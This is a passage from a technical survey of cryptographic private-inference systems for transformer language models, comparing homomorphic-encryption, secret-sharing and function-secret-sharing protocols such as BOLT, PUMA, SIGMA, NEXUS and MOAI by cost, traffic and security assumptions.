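For the same single product, BOLT needs 13 ciphertexts, 768 multiplications and 43 rotations. FASTLMPI needs the same number of multiplications, so it saves only the rotations, but the client has to encrypt 768 ciphertexts instead of 12. At Gazelle's timings, the server's computation time would fall from about 19 to 8 milliseconds, a much smaller speedup than the 40-fold one in the table.

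For a whole inference with BERT-base, Chen and colleagues report 54 to 64 percent less running time than BOLT on these networks and 72.2 percent less communication, though their totals of 20.49 GB against BOLT's 72.21 GB give 71.6 percent. They calculated both the times and the traffic by adding up separately measured operations rather than measuring a complete run.

FASTLMPI's reported total also appears to omit some communication. Under its packing rule, one cross term for one head takes 130 ciphertexts, or 46 MB. The 24 cross terms needed to multiply queries by keys would therefore take 1.1 GB per layer, or 13.2 GB for the model. GELU adds another 11.1 GB by the paper's measurements, so these two steps exceed the reported total. The softmax figure also appears too low, because it corresponds to 14 ciphertexts, while a single encrypted copy of one layer's scores would fill 24. The claimed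 savings over BOLT are therefore unreliable. Even the reported total is more than twice the 8.58 GB that the same comparison lists for BumbleBee.

### Random masks prepared before the input

In June 2026, Yang and colleagues described a way to do all the encrypted work before the input arrives. For a weight product, it matches the preparation that Hao and colleagues had outlined for Iron:

XW = UW + (X − U)W,

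where U is a random matrix, or mask, chosen by the client. The parties compute shares of UW under encryption in advance. Online, the client sends X₀ − U, and the server adds X₁ to get X − U and multiplies it by W without encryption. The parties need a new mask for every inference and idle time to prepare it, while Nimbus needs a client that returns often.

The newer part of the paper extends the method to attention products. Let D = X − U, and let Q_u = UW_q and K_u = UW_k be the queries and keys that the mask alone would produce. Then

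QKᵀ = Q_uK_uᵀ + Q_u(DW_k)ᵀ + (DW_q)K_uᵀ + (DW_q)(DW_k)ᵀ.

As an example with single numbers, suppose the input is 3, the mask is 1, the query weight is 2 and the key weight is 5. The query is then 6, the key is 15, and their product, 90, is the sum of the four terms 10, 20, 20 and 40.

The first term does not depend on the input, so the server can multiply the two ciphertexts offline. It can compute the last term without encryption because it knows D and the weights. For the two middle terms, the client decrypts masked versions of Q_uW_kᵀ and W_qK_uᵀ in advance. Online, the parties exchange masked shares of X and compute the rest locally. This gives them additive shares of the scores without computing shares of Q and K separately. The client must store about 19 MB per layer for each future inference.

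These identities hold for any matrices, so the method works with different encryption schemes and packings. Yang and colleagues also claim that the method's online communication for attention grows linearly with the number of tokens m, while Beaver triples need m². Their protocol does not support this claim for the second attention product, where the parties exchange masked attention weights with m² entries per head. For the scores, communication with a matrix triple also grows only linearly with m, because the parties open masked versions of Q and K instead of the score table.

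At 128 tokens, the new method sends about 12.6 MB per layer to multiply attention weights by values if each head has its own masks, as the security proof requires. Using matrix triples takes 4.7 MB, but the new method also covers the output projection.

The security argument also has a gap. The proof assumes masks that are uniform over the whole range, but the method restricts them to the range from 0 to p/8, where p is the modulus, to avoid conversions between moduli. Inputs can lie between −p/4 and p/4. With p = 64, a mask U runs from 0 to 7 and an input X from −16 to 15, so a server that sees X − U = 15 knows X is 15. The leak is negligible if the modulus is far larger than the inputs, but the stated bounds do not guarantee this.

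Yang and colleagues give only a theoretical analysis and plan to publish measurements later, so there is no measured gain to compare with those of the other systems.

### EncFormer and fewer conversions

EncFormer, which Zhu and colleagues published in April 2026, keeps each matrix product entirely under encryption and uses shares only for the non-linear functions. After a non-linear function, the client, which holds the key, encrypts its share, and the server adds its own share to get an encryption of the full matrix X. The server then computes XW by multiplying the ciphertexts by its unencrypted weights.

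EncFormer also uses the complex CKKS slots to process two input columns at once. For example, it can store the inputs 1 and 2 as 1 + 2i and the weights 5 and 6 as 5 − 6i. Their product is 17 + 4i, and its real part, 17, is the inner product 1 × 5 + 2 × 6. The server extracts the real part by adding the product's complex conjugate and halving the sum.

For an attention product, both Q and K stay encrypted, so there are no cross terms. The server computes the score matrix by diagonals, as BOLT does, but gets two diagonals from each multiplication:

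Q ⊙ (K_t + iK_{t+m/2}) = Q ⊙ K_t + i(Q ⊙ K_{t+m/2}).

Here ⊙ is slot-by-slot multiplication, and K_t is K with its rows shifted by t tokens. Adding up the columns gives one diagonal in the real part and another in the imaginary part. The parties convert the scores to shares for softmax, then encrypt the attention weights again and multiply them by the values under encryption.

Zhu and colleagues compare the number of operations per layer for BERT-base with 128 tokens, assuming 16,384 slots for every system.

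| System | Queries by keys: rotations | Queries by keys: ciphertext products | Attention weights by values: rotations | Attention weights by values: ciphertext products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 13,824 | 1,536 | 21,420 | 768 |
| BLB | 512 | 768 | 824 | 1,536 |
| EncFormer | 630 | 448 | 1,524 | 384 |

EncFormer needs more rotations than BLB but fewer ciphertext products. Using measured times for each operation, Zhu and colleagues estimate 7.2 seconds for both attention products in EncFormer, 9.2 in BLB and 87.8 in BOLT. EncFormer also does some rearrangement on the unencrypted weights, with the server permuting their columns in advance so that each product comes out in the order the next step needs.

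On BERT-base with 128 tokens, EncFormer took 2.1 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, compared with 2.5 for BLB and 4.3 for BumbleBee. At 100 megabits per second with a delay of 80 milliseconds, the times were 8.9, 13.2 and 21.3 minutes. Zhu and colleagues took the results for BLB and BumbleBee from those systems' papers, so the hardware differs. They ran EncFormer's local computation on an A100 graphics processor and calculated the network time from the traffic and number of rounds. Without encryption, the same processor runs the model in 4.5 milliseconds.

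Part of the gain comes from changes to the model. EncFormer replaces softmax with a fifth power divided by a fixed constant, and layer normalisation with a fixed scale. These changes require retraining, and accuracy fell from 92.4 to 91.8 percent on SST-2 and from 72.6 to 70.0 percent on RTE.

The reported 2.2 GB of online traffic excludes the ciphertexts used to convert data to and from secret-shared form. Zhu and colleagues say that these add about 10 percent, but their counts imply more. Each layer converts 72 ciphertexts, so the model's 12 layers convert 864. Even with only two 64-bit words per coefficient, these would take about 0.9 GB, or 40 percent of the reported traffic.

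## Adding a third party, as in PUMA and SIGMA

Two parties need encryption, oblivious transfer or a dealer's triples because neither can compute a cross term alone. In PUMA, three servers hold overlapping shares, so for every cross term some server holds both factors. SIGMA has two computing parties and a dealer, as MPCFormer does, but its dealer also prepares keys for truncation and the non-linear functions. Both systems reduce the matrix products to ordinary integer arithmetic, but the client and the model's owner must trust certain parties not to collude.

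### Three servers with two parts each

Replicated sharing splits a number x into three random parts such that x = x₀ + x₁ + x₂ (mod 2^ℓ). Server 0 holds x₀ and x₁, server 1 holds x₁ and x₂, and server 2 holds x₂ and x₀. Each server lacks one random part, so it learns nothing about x, but any two servers together hold all three parts.

The product of two shared matrices X and Y expands into nine products XᵢYⱼ, and for each of them some server holds both factors. Server 0 computes

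Z₀ = X₀Y₀ + X₁Y₀ + X₀Y₁.

Server 1 uses the same formula with every index raised by one, and server 2 with every index raised by two, counting 3 as 0. The three results cover all nine products, so they add up to XY. Since Z₀ = X₀(Y₀ + Y₁) + X₁Y₀, each server does two matrix multiplications on unencrypted numbers.

Each server now holds one part of the result but needs two for the next product. Server 1 sends its part to server 0, server 2 to server 1, and server 0 to server 2. This exchange is the only communication, apart from truncation. The servers mask their parts before sending them, because server 0 knows X₁ and Y₁ and could subtract X₁Y₁ from server 1's unmasked part, Z₁. That would leave X₂Y₁ + X₁Y₂, which depends on X₂ and Y₂, the parts server 0 must not learn.

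The three masks add up to zero, so they do not change the result. The servers can generate them without further messages. In *PraxiMLP* (2025), a three-party system for small neural networks, each party sends a random seed to the next party in a circle during set-up, so each server knows two seeds. In the usual method, each server expands its two seeds into random matrices and subtracts one from the other to get its mask. The masks sum to zero because each random matrix is added in one mask and subtracted in another.

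The table shows the multiplication of 6 by 9 modulo 256.

| Server | Parts of 6 | Parts of 9 | Local result | Mask | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200, 100 | 77, 50 | 76 | 20 | 96 to server 2 |
| 1 | 100, 218 | 50, 138 | 4 | 90 | 94 to server 0 |
| 2 | 218, 200 | 138, 77 | 230 | 146 | 120 to server 1 |

The masked results 96, 94 and 120 add up to 310, which is 54 modulo 256. Server 0 ends up with 96 and 94, server 1 with 94 and 120, and server 2 with 120 and 96.

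To multiply an m × n matrix by an n × k matrix, each server sends one ℓ-bit number per entry of the result, or mkℓ bits in total. For a 128 × 768 result with 64-bit shares, each server sends 0.8 MB, regardless of the inner dimension n. The output projection and the narrowing feed-forward product therefore require the same amount of communication, although the second has four times as many multiplications. With matrix Beaver triples, each party would send 5.5 MB for the first and 22 MB for the second.

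All the matrix products in a BERT-base layer take 28 MB of traffic in total across the three servers, compared with 44 MB in BOLT, a modest reduction over the best encrypted methods. The greater advantage is in computation, since the servers handle no ciphertexts.

### PUMA's measurements

*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) applied replicated sharing to unmodified language models. The model's owner sends shares of the weights to the three servers, and the client sends shares of the input. The servers return shares of the answer. As in CrypTen, they compute attention products the same way as weight products.

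The largest model PUMA tested was LLaMA-7B, which ran on three Alibaba Cloud machines with 128 threads and 1 TB of memory each. The paper gives the bandwidth as "20GB" and the round-trip delay as 0.1 milliseconds.

| Input tokens | Output tokens | Time (s) | Traffic (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 122.0 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 1 | 200.5 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 2 | 364.5 | 3.86 |

The paper's title and abstract give about five minutes per token, and *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, repeats that figure. Both single-token runs in the table took less time, one about two minutes and the other just over three. Sending 1.79 GB takes less than a second even at 20 gigabits per second, so nearly all of this time went to computation.

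BumbleBee took 478 seconds for the same task with eight input tokens, on a much slower network. It sent about 2 GB for the matrix products, while the formula above gives about 0.29 GB for PUMA.

Dong and colleagues tested BERT-base with 128 tokens on smaller machines and a 5-gigabit network. PUMA took 33.9 seconds and 10.8 GB of traffic, compared with 55.3 seconds and 12.1 GB for MPCFormer with its original softmax and GELU. According to the formulas, replicated sharing should reduce the traffic of the matrix products from 1.6 to 0.34 GB. This would explain nearly all of the difference in traffic, though other changes may have offset one another.

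PUMA's embedding lookup needs more work than MPCFormer's. The client sends only a shared token number, and the servers compare it with every position in the vocabulary to produce a vector with a single 1. Dong and colleagues say this reduces PUMA's advantage on longer texts. With 64 input tokens, GPT-2 needed 7.8 GB in PUMA and 7.3 GB in MPCFormer.

### Masked values in SIGMA

In SIGMA, published in 2024, the dealer chooses a random mask r for every value x in the computation. Both computing parties know the masked value x̂ = x + r, but neither knows r. For a matrix product, the dealer chooses masks A for X, B for Y and R for the result, and gives the parties additive shares of A, B and AB + R. The masked product is

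XY + R = X̂Ŷ − X̂B − AŶ + (AB + R).

Both parties know X̂ and Ŷ, so each can compute a share of the right-hand side from its shares of the other terms. They exchange these shares and add them, which gives both of them the masked product. For 6 × 9 modulo 256 with masks 100, 30 and 70, the parties know X̂ = 106 and Ŷ = 39. The formula gives 38 − 108 − 60 + 254 = 124, which is the product 54 plus its mask 70.

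SIGMA's multiplication protocol uses the same kind of material as a Beaver triple, but the parties already hold the masked inputs from an earlier step, so they open only the masked result. Each party sends one number per entry of the result, as in PUMA. SIGMA uses 50-bit numbers for BERT-base and packs them without gaps, so a 128 × 768 result takes 0.6 MB per party. The local work is matrix multiplication, which runs on a graphics processor using a standard library.

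The model's owner also has to send its masked weights once. For Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, these would take about 78 GB, so the reported online traffic of 18.9 GB must not include them.

### Why the keys are large

After multiplying, the parties have to truncate a value they see only in masked form. In the example, they want 54/4, rounded down to 13, but they hold 124 and the dealer knows the mask 70. Dividing both by 4 and rounding down gives 31 and 17, whose difference is 14. This is one too many because subtracting the last two bits, which are worth 0 in 124 and 2 in 70, requires a borrow. The parties must test for this borrow without learning the mask, and larger values need a similar test for wrapping around the modulus.

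Function secret sharing solves this problem. It splits a function g into two keys, one per party, neither of which reveals g. Each party evaluates its key on the same public input without exchanging messages, and the two outputs add up to g's value. Here the public input is the last two bits of the masked value, and the secret function tests whether they are smaller than the last two bits of the mask.

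The dealer has to encode the secret threshold so that neither party can find it. Gupta and colleagues give the size of a key for an n-bit comparison as 129(n − 7) + 254 bits when n is larger than 7. Truncating a 50-bit number by 12 bits takes two such keys and some further material, about 5,330 bits in total, or more than 100 times the size of the number. The dealer must also make new keys for every value, since masks, like Beaver triples, cannot be reused.

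For the output projection in BERT-base, shares of the three matrices in the product formula take 4.9 MB per party, while the keys for truncating its result take 65 MB. Gupta and colleagues report 45 GB of keys per party for one inference with BERT-large. If every matrix product uses their general truncation protocol, about 25 GB of that is for truncation. Most of the rest is for the non-linear functions.

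### SIGMA's measurements

Gupta and colleagues reported 1.6 seconds for GPT-2 and 44 seconds for Llama 2 with 13 billion weights in a preprint, then 1.5 and 37.6 seconds in the published version. Each computing party had an A6000 graphics processor and 1 TB of memory, and the network carried 9.4 gigabits per second with a delay of 0.05 milliseconds. The times are for one pass over 128 tokens, so generating a longer text requires new keys for each further token.

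| Model | Keys per party (GB) | Making keys (s) | Sending keys (s) | Online time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 16.8 | 1.4 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| BERT-large | 45.5 | 3.8 | 38.7 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2 | 14.3 | 1.3 | 12.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 255.4 | 20.1 | 217.4 | 23.1 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 419.0 | 40.6 | 356.6 | 37.6 |

Including the offline phase, SIGMA takes about 15 seconds for GPT-2 and more than seven minutes for the largest model. It is still faster than CrypTen, which took 20.5 seconds for GPT-2 excluding the offline phase. Without protection, a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model takes 0.37 seconds.

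The keys also slow down the online phase, because each party has to move them from main memory to its graphics processor. For BERT-large, this transfer takes half of the online time, and communication takes another 28 percent.

In the largest model, the non-linear functions took only 8.0 of the 37.6 seconds. Most of the remaining time went to the matrix products and their truncations, including the loading of keys and weights, so the linear layers were the main bottleneck even though SIGMA performs no encrypted multiplication.

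*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made SIGMA's approach 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast on BERT and GPT-style models. It replaced the separate protocols for truncation and each non-linear function with one general scheme, which also made the keys 20 to 24 percent smaller. The paper assumes public weights unless stated otherwise, which lets each server multiply its own share by W without any communication.

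Public weights also help to explain the speed of the system in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026). In a competition, it averaged 9.2 milliseconds per sample on two servers with H100 GPUs, processing samples in batches of 64. Its specialised model predicts whether a drug binds to a protein. Its speed is therefore not comparable with that of private inference on a language model whose weights are secret.

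### Servers that deviate from the protocol

PUMA and SIGMA assume semi-honest parties. *Mosformer*, presented by Cheng, Xia and colleagues in October 2025, allows one of three servers to deviate in any way, for example by sending false values. The honest servers detect this and stop, so they never accept a wrong answer, but a cheating server can still prevent an inference from finishing.

Replicated sharing by itself catches some errors, because two servers hold each part and the servers can compare the copies when they open a value. This comparison doesn't catch an error in a product, because only one server computes each Zᵢ. If server 2 adds 5 to its local result in the earlier example, the servers get consistent shares of 59 instead of 54.

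A common remedy is a message authentication code. The servers hold shares of a secret random key and separately compute the product of the key and the result. If the key is 11, the correct result of 54 gives a second value of 11 × 54 = 82 modulo 256, while the altered result of 59 gives 137. To hide the error, server 2 would have to add 55 to the second value, but it cannot work out that number without the key. The check needs a wider ring than the one in this example, because modulo 256 an error of 128 could go undetected for half of all keys.

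Mosformer uses such checks in its protocols for comparisons and table lookups. For matrix products it uses the protocols of Falcon, an earlier three-party system for image recognition. It replaces SIGMA's trusted dealer by having the three servers take turns making keys for the other two, which verify that the keys are well formed.

Cheng and colleagues report no separate figures for matrix products, but they measured the whole system with and without protection against cheating. The table shows results for BERT-base with 128 tokens at 1 gigabit per second. Cheng and colleagues ran the BumbleBee and SHAFT code on their own machines.

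| System | Online time (s) | Offline time (s) | Online traffic (GB) | Offline traffic (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee | 184.9 | 0 | 6.40 | 0 |
| SHAFT | 171.3 | 39.4 | 10.46 | 4.92 |
| Mosformer, semi-honest | 20.1 | 323.3 | 1.15 | 40.42 |
| Mosformer, protected | 59.5 | 547.7 | 4.60 | 67.35 |

Protection against cheating tripled Mosformer's online time and quadrupled its online traffic. Cheng and colleagues emphasise that the protected version is still up to nine times as fast online as semi-honest two-party systems. The factor of nine comes from a comparison with a published time for BOLT, and against BumbleBee it is 3.1. With the offline phase included, protected Mosformer is slower than BumbleBee, needing about 607 seconds and 72 GB of traffic compared with 185 seconds and 6.4 GB.

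Unlike BumbleBee, Mosformer protects against cheating. Cheng and colleagues describe such protection as an open challenge in two-party transformer inference, so for now a third server may be the only practical way to get it.

### Whether the servers can be independent

None of these systems protects the client if certain pairs of parties collude. In PUMA and Mosformer, any two servers can add up their parts and read both the input and the weights. In SIGMA, as in MPCFormer, either computing party could do the same with the dealer's help.

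The client can limit this risk by taking part itself. Dong and colleagues mention an arrangement in which the model's owner, the client and an outside company act as the three servers. The client then only has to trust the outside company not to help the owner. But the workload is heavy. Two 64-bit parts for every weight of LLaMA-7B take about 108 GB of memory, and SIGMA needs 255 GB of keys for one pass through a model of similar size. Most clients would have to use rented servers, and their protection would then depend on who runs those servers.

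There is a reasonable case for trusting such servers. Gupta and colleagues point out that a provider may not want to see its customers' data, since it could be liable after a breach or an employee's misconduct. A provider with this motive has little to gain from collusion. Splitting the data into shares also forces an intruder to break into two organisations instead of one. A dealer is easier to isolate than a computing server because it finishes its work before the input exists.

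Two operators can collude without leaving a trace in the protocol by copying their shares during a normal run and combining them later. Mosformer's checks would not detect this. A court could also order both operators to hand over their data. The provider takes a risk too, since two outside operators could reconstruct the weights it wants to protect.

Using independently run machines can also reduce speed. PUMA and SIGMA were tested with short network delays, which suggests that the machines were in the same data centre, whose operator might have access to all of them. On a network with 305 megabits per second and a delay of 60 milliseconds, SIGMA took 53 seconds instead of 1.5 for GPT-2, and 8.3 minutes instead of 38 seconds for the largest model. Sending the largest model's keys over that network would take about three hours.

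The assumption is most convincing when the client's side chooses one of the operators. For example, a group of hospitals could run one server while the provider runs another. The assumption is much weaker when a commercial provider selects and pays every operator, because the client must then trust the provider's choice of partners and cannot check whether they are independent.

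## Computing the whole model under encryption, as in NEXUS and MOAI

In Iron, BOLT and BumbleBee, the client has to stay connected for the whole inference because the parties keep returning to secret shares. A non-interactive protocol needs only one message in each direction. The client sends its encrypted input and can then disconnect. The server evaluates every layer on ciphertexts, including softmax and GELU, and returns an encrypted answer. There are no shares, so there are no cross terms, and the client doesn't have to trust a dealer or a second server. *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents NEXUS as the first non-interactive protocol for transformers.

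The encrypted result of each product goes straight into the next step. In the earlier systems, the client encrypted the data afresh between steps, which removed the noise and allowed a new packing. Here the server must track how many more multiplications each ciphertext can undergo and produce each result in the packing that the next step needs.

### Levels and bootstrapping in CKKS

NEXUS and its successors use CKKS, which computes with approximate real numbers. As in the fixed-point format, the client multiplies each number by a fixed scale and rounds it. The server divides by that scale after each multiplication. This division, called rescaling, has the same effect as truncation but needs no messages.

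Rescaling also shrinks the ciphertext modulus. The modulus is a product of primes, most of them about as large as the scale, and each rescaling removes one. The ciphertext's level is the number of rescalings it has left. At level 0 the server has to bootstrap before it can multiply again.

A ciphertext at level 0 decrypts correctly modulo the last prime, q₀. If the server reads the same two polynomials modulo the full product Q, an unknown multiple of q₀ appears:

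c₀ + c₁s = m + e + q₀I (mod Q).

The server has to remove q₀I without seeing it. It uses a sine wave with period q₀, which has the same value at m and at m + q₀I and is almost a straight line near zero. If q₀ is 1,000, m is 3 and I is 2, then (1,000/2π) × sin(2π × 2,003/1,000) ≈ 2.9998. The server approximates the sine with a polynomial. It also has to move the coefficients into slots beforehand and back afterwards, which takes many rotations.

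Bootstrapping itself uses 14 of the 35 levels in NEXUS, leaving 21 for the model. Supporting 35 levels requires polynomials with 65,536 coefficients and a modulus of 1,763 bits. A ciphertext can therefore take up to 29 MB, about 96 times as much as in BumbleBee, although it holds only four times as many values.

A high level also slows down every operation, because the server processes one polynomial for each remaining prime. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOAI*, measured 10.2 seconds for the query, key and value products, which started at level 15. The output projection, which has a third as many multiplications, started at level 2 and took 0.41 seconds. The same number of multiplications therefore took about eight times as long at the higher level.

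The best places to bootstrap are those with few ciphertexts. In NEXUS, the GELU output fills 12 ciphertexts and the result of the narrowing product fills three, so the server bootstraps after that product. MOAI's softmax needs at least 20 levels if the server evaluates it in one go, so the server bootstraps halfway through, when it has added up the exponentials and the sums fit into one ciphertext per head. This lets the two products before softmax run ten levels lower.

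### Weight products in NEXUS

Like Nimbus and FASTLMPI, NEXUS computes a weight product XW by scaling rows of W by entries of X. If the client sent each entry in its own ciphertext, with the entry repeated in every slot, a 128 × 768 input would take 98,304 ciphertexts.

NEXUS places the entries in coefficients instead, so two ciphertexts are enough, and the server expands them. The expansion relies on the fact that a constant polynomial has the same value at every point and therefore encodes a vector with that value in every slot. It works like BumbleBee's interleaving in reverse. For the polynomial 7 + 3X + 5X² + 2X³ with N = 4, it proceeds as follows:

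1. The server replaces X with X⁵, which equals −X, and adds the result to the original. This leaves 14 + 10X².
2. It divides the original by X, which gives 3 + 5X + 2X² − 7X³, and does the same again. This leaves 6 + 4X².
3. It replaces X with X³, which turns X² into −X², and adds as before. From the two polynomials and copies of them divided by X², it gets the constants 28, 20, 12 and 8, which are four times the original entries.

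Every replacement needs a key switch. The expansion takes about two key switches per entry, or nearly 200,000 for this input.

NEXUS can instead expand the weights, which spreads this work over many inputs. As in Nimbus, the server encrypts its weights W and sends them to the client once. The client expands them, draws a random matrix U and computes an encryption of UW. It adds a second layer of encryption under its own key and returns the result. The server then removes the first layer. When the input X arrives, the client sends X − U, and the server adds (X − U)W to the encrypted UW, as in the mask-based methods above, to get XW encrypted under the client's key.

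In a single-threaded test with 256 inputs, a 128 × 768 by 768 × 768 product took 1.31 seconds on average, 1.2 times as fast as in BOLT. But this method works only for the first layer, because the client doesn't know the inputs to later layers. The server has to compute the other weight products on ciphertexts.

### NEXUS compared with BOLT

For BERT-base with 128 tokens, NEXUS needs 164 MB of traffic per input, while BOLT needs 59.61 GB and 10,509 rounds of communication. Zhang, Yang and colleagues calculate that one BOLT inference costs $5.44 at Amazon's prices, nearly all of it for traffic. The GPU version of NEXUS costs about $0.05 per inference.

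Whether NEXUS is faster than BOLT depends on the network and the hardware. On 32 processor threads, NEXUS took 857 seconds per input, which is 3.6 times as fast as BOLT on a network of 100 megabits per second with a delay of 80 milliseconds. On a network of 3 gigabits per second, however, BOLT took 185 seconds. NEXUS took 37.3 seconds on four A100 graphics processors, but BOLT ran without any.

These times are also averages over a batch, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues obtained them more or less by adding up separately measured steps. The steps do not fit together as described. Multiplying queries by keys produces the score matrix by diagonals, which spreads each row over different ciphertexts, but NEXUS's softmax requires a whole row in the slots of one ciphertext. Zhang, Wang and colleagues object that the reported times leave out the necessary conversions and that the NEXUS paper does not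 specify how to multiply attention weights by values. They also found that the layer normalisation produces intermediate values on the order of d³, about 450 million for BERT-base, which exceed the range the encryption supports. The 37.3 seconds is therefore better read as an estimate than as the time of a complete inference.

### One attention block in MOAI

MOAI avoids conversions by alternating between two arrangements. It puts each column of the input in its own ciphertext, so BERT-base needs 768 ciphertexts. As in BOLT, the server builds each output column of a weight product from the input columns. Because each column has its own ciphertext, the server can do this by scaling and adding whole ciphertexts, without rotations. The result is again in columns.

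To multiply queries by keys, the server computes the score matrix by diagonals, as in BOLT, but it can now rotate each column of K separately, so it doesn't need BOLT's masks and extra multiplications. In the BOLT example, the columns of Q were (1, 3) and (2, 4), and those of K were (5, 7) and (6, 8). For the second diagonal, the server rotates the columns of K to (7, 5) and (8, 6), multiplies them entrywise by the columns of Q, and adds the products to get (7, 15) + (16, 24) = (23, 39).

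The scores are now in diagonals, which suits softmax because slot i of every diagonal contains an entry from row i. Adding the exponentials of all the diagonals therefore gives the sum of the exponentials in each row without rotations.

The second attention product multiplies the attention weights, packed by diagonals, by the values, packed by columns, again as in BOLT. Each diagonal already has its own ciphertext, so the server doesn't have to extract it with masks. The result is packed by columns, as the output projection requires.

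A column for 128 tokens would fill only 128 of the 32,768 slots, so MOAI processes 256 inputs together. It interleaves their columns, so (5, 7) and (1, 2) become (5, 1, 7, 2). Rotating this by two slots gives (7, 2, 5, 1), which contains both columns correctly rotated. If the columns were placed end to end as (5, 7, 1, 2), rotating by one slot would give (7, 1, 2, 5), which moves entries from one input into the other. End-to-end packing needs two rotations and two masks to rotate both columns correctly.

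In one layer, multiplying queries by keys takes 384 rotations per input, and multiplying attention weights by values takes 420. Zhang, Wang and colleagues count 9,648 rotations for all the matrix products in BERT-base, compared with 22,224 for a system called THOR and more than 221,184 for NEXUS. The table shows their counts of key switches in one layer, covering both rotations and multiplications of two ciphertexts.

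| Product | NEXUS | THOR | MOAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 768 | 192 | 0 |
| Queries by keys | 780 | 460 | 390 |
| Attention weights by values | not specified | 492 | 444 |
| Output projection | 9,216 | 122 | 0 |
| Feed-forward, widening | 1,536 | 448 | 0 |
| Feed-forward, narrowing | 6,144 | 160 | 0 |

Such counts predict running time poorly when the levels differ. On an H200 GPU, MOAI took 8.55 seconds to multiply queries by keys at level 14 and 0.26 seconds to multiply attention weights by values at level 3, although the second product uses slightly more rotations.

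### THOR and the size of the batch

Kim, in *Efficient Homomorphic Matrix Computation for Secure Transformer Inference*, describes THOR, which stores all matrices by diagonals. It distinguishes upper diagonals, which start in the first row, from lower diagonals, which start in the first column. If C = AB, then

L_r(C) = Σ_ℓ ρ^r(U_{ℓ−r}(A)) ⊙ L_ℓ(B),

where U and L are upper and lower diagonals and ρ^r rotates by r slots. For A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 7], [6, 8]], the main diagonal of C is (1, 4) × (5, 8) + (2, 3) × (6, 7) = (17, 53). The result is in the same form as B, so it can enter another product. In a weight product, the server takes its weights as A and rotates them in advance. Each product uses two levels, one for a mask and one for the multiplication.

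THOR puts 16 diagonals from every head into one ciphertext, so it uses the slots well even with a single input. It ran BERT-base with 128 tokens in about ten minutes on one A100, and accuracy fell by 0.8 percent.

MOAI took 284 seconds per input on the same type of processor, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues present as a 52.8 percent reduction from THOR's 602 seconds. But MOAI's figure appears to be an average over a full batch of 256 inputs, since its separate H200 result of 141 seconds is explicitly reported that way. A single input needs the same server operations as a full batch, which would take about 10 hours on the H200 and 20 hours on the A100. THOR would answer in about ten minutes, so it is much better for a single question. MOAI suits a client that wants to classify hundreds of documents overnight. All the inputs in a batch have to come from the same client, because each ciphertext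 has only one key.

Kim gives NEXUS's running time as 2.7 hours. This is close to 256 times the published 37.3 seconds, so it may be the time for a full batch.

### Products, bootstrapping and non-linear functions

The table divides the published times in seconds per input. The last column includes the final classification or choice of a word.

| System, hardware and model | Matrix products | Bootstrapping | Non-linear functions and other steps |
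|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS, 32 threads, BERT-base | 146 | 534 | 177 |
| NEXUS, four A100s, BERT-base | 5.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 |
| THOR, one A100, BERT-base | 205.5 | 337.9 | 58.9 |
| MOAI, one A100, BERT-base | 50.4 | 227.8 | 5.7 |
| MOAI, one H200, BERT-base | 34.6 | 104.5 | 2.2 |
| MOAI, one GPU, Llama 3 8B, 8 tokens | 187.9 | 26.8 | 9.9 |

With BERT-base, bootstrapping takes 56 to 80 percent of the running time. MOAI computes the matrix products four times as fast as THOR, but its total running time is still about half of THOR's because so much of it is bootstrapping.

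The proportions are reversed for Llama 3 8B, whose rows have 4,096 entries instead of 768. The work for the weight products grows with the square of this width, while the number of values to refresh grows linearly, so products take 84 percent of the time and bootstrapping takes 12 percent.

The time reported for the narrowing product in the Llama result looks too high. This product has 3.5 times as many multiplications as the output projection and starts at the same level, yet it took 38 times as long. If it had taken only 3.5 times as long, the products would still account for about 80 percent.

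### Feed-forward layers for a single token

Column packing works well with many tokens or inputs, but a single token is only one vector. Tests by Garimella and colleagues in December 2025 showed that the baby-step giant-step method is much faster than row-by-row multiplication for a vector. It also uses one level, while the row-by-row method uses two because it needs a mask to collect its results. Saving a level can matter more than saving rotations if it avoids a bootstrapping operation.

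Garimella and colleagues also tested the whole feed-forward part of a GPT-2 layer, which took 62.2 seconds. Without GELU it took 14.9 seconds, so the polynomial for GELU and the bootstrapping before it took about three quarters of the time. Removing GELU also lets the server merge the two weight matrices into one, which reduced the time to 5.4 seconds. But removing GELU raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, from 2.69 to 3.34 in models trained on program code.

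Faster processors alone would not help much. In the same tests, the basic operations performed only about 0.1 integer operations per byte moved to or from memory, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

### Llama 3 8B on one graphics processor

In September 2026, Fan, Chen and colleagues described Themis in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*. Themis runs all 32 layers of the model in sequence on one H100 graphics processor. One pass over a 128-token prompt took 366.4 seconds, or 2.9 seconds per prompt token, and used 58.9 GiB of the processor's memory. Unlike MOAI's times, this time does not depend on a large batch.

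The server has to encode each set of weights as a polynomial before it can multiply a ciphertext by it. With a THOR-style packing, each layer needed 425,984 such polynomials. Storing them would take more than 200 GB per layer even at the lowest possible level, so the server has to create them again for every inference. The main improvement in Themis is to arrange the data so that one encoded set of weights works for several ciphertexts with different tokens. In the first layer, this reduced the encoding time from 30.3 to 1.1 seconds and the time for all weight products from 41.4 to 5.3 seconds. The whole model ran 4.5 times as fast as with the THOR-style packing.

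A middle layer of Themis took 11.1 seconds. Of that, the weight products and the activation function together took 5.7 seconds, bootstrapping took 2.3 seconds, and the attention products and softmax together took 1.4 seconds.

The evidence on accuracy is incomplete. Replacing the non-linear functions with polynomials raised perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79 in an unencrypted test on 1,016 tokens. Fan and colleagues leave the perplexity for encrypted runs blank, but they report that three encrypted runs on one prompt all gave the expected next token.

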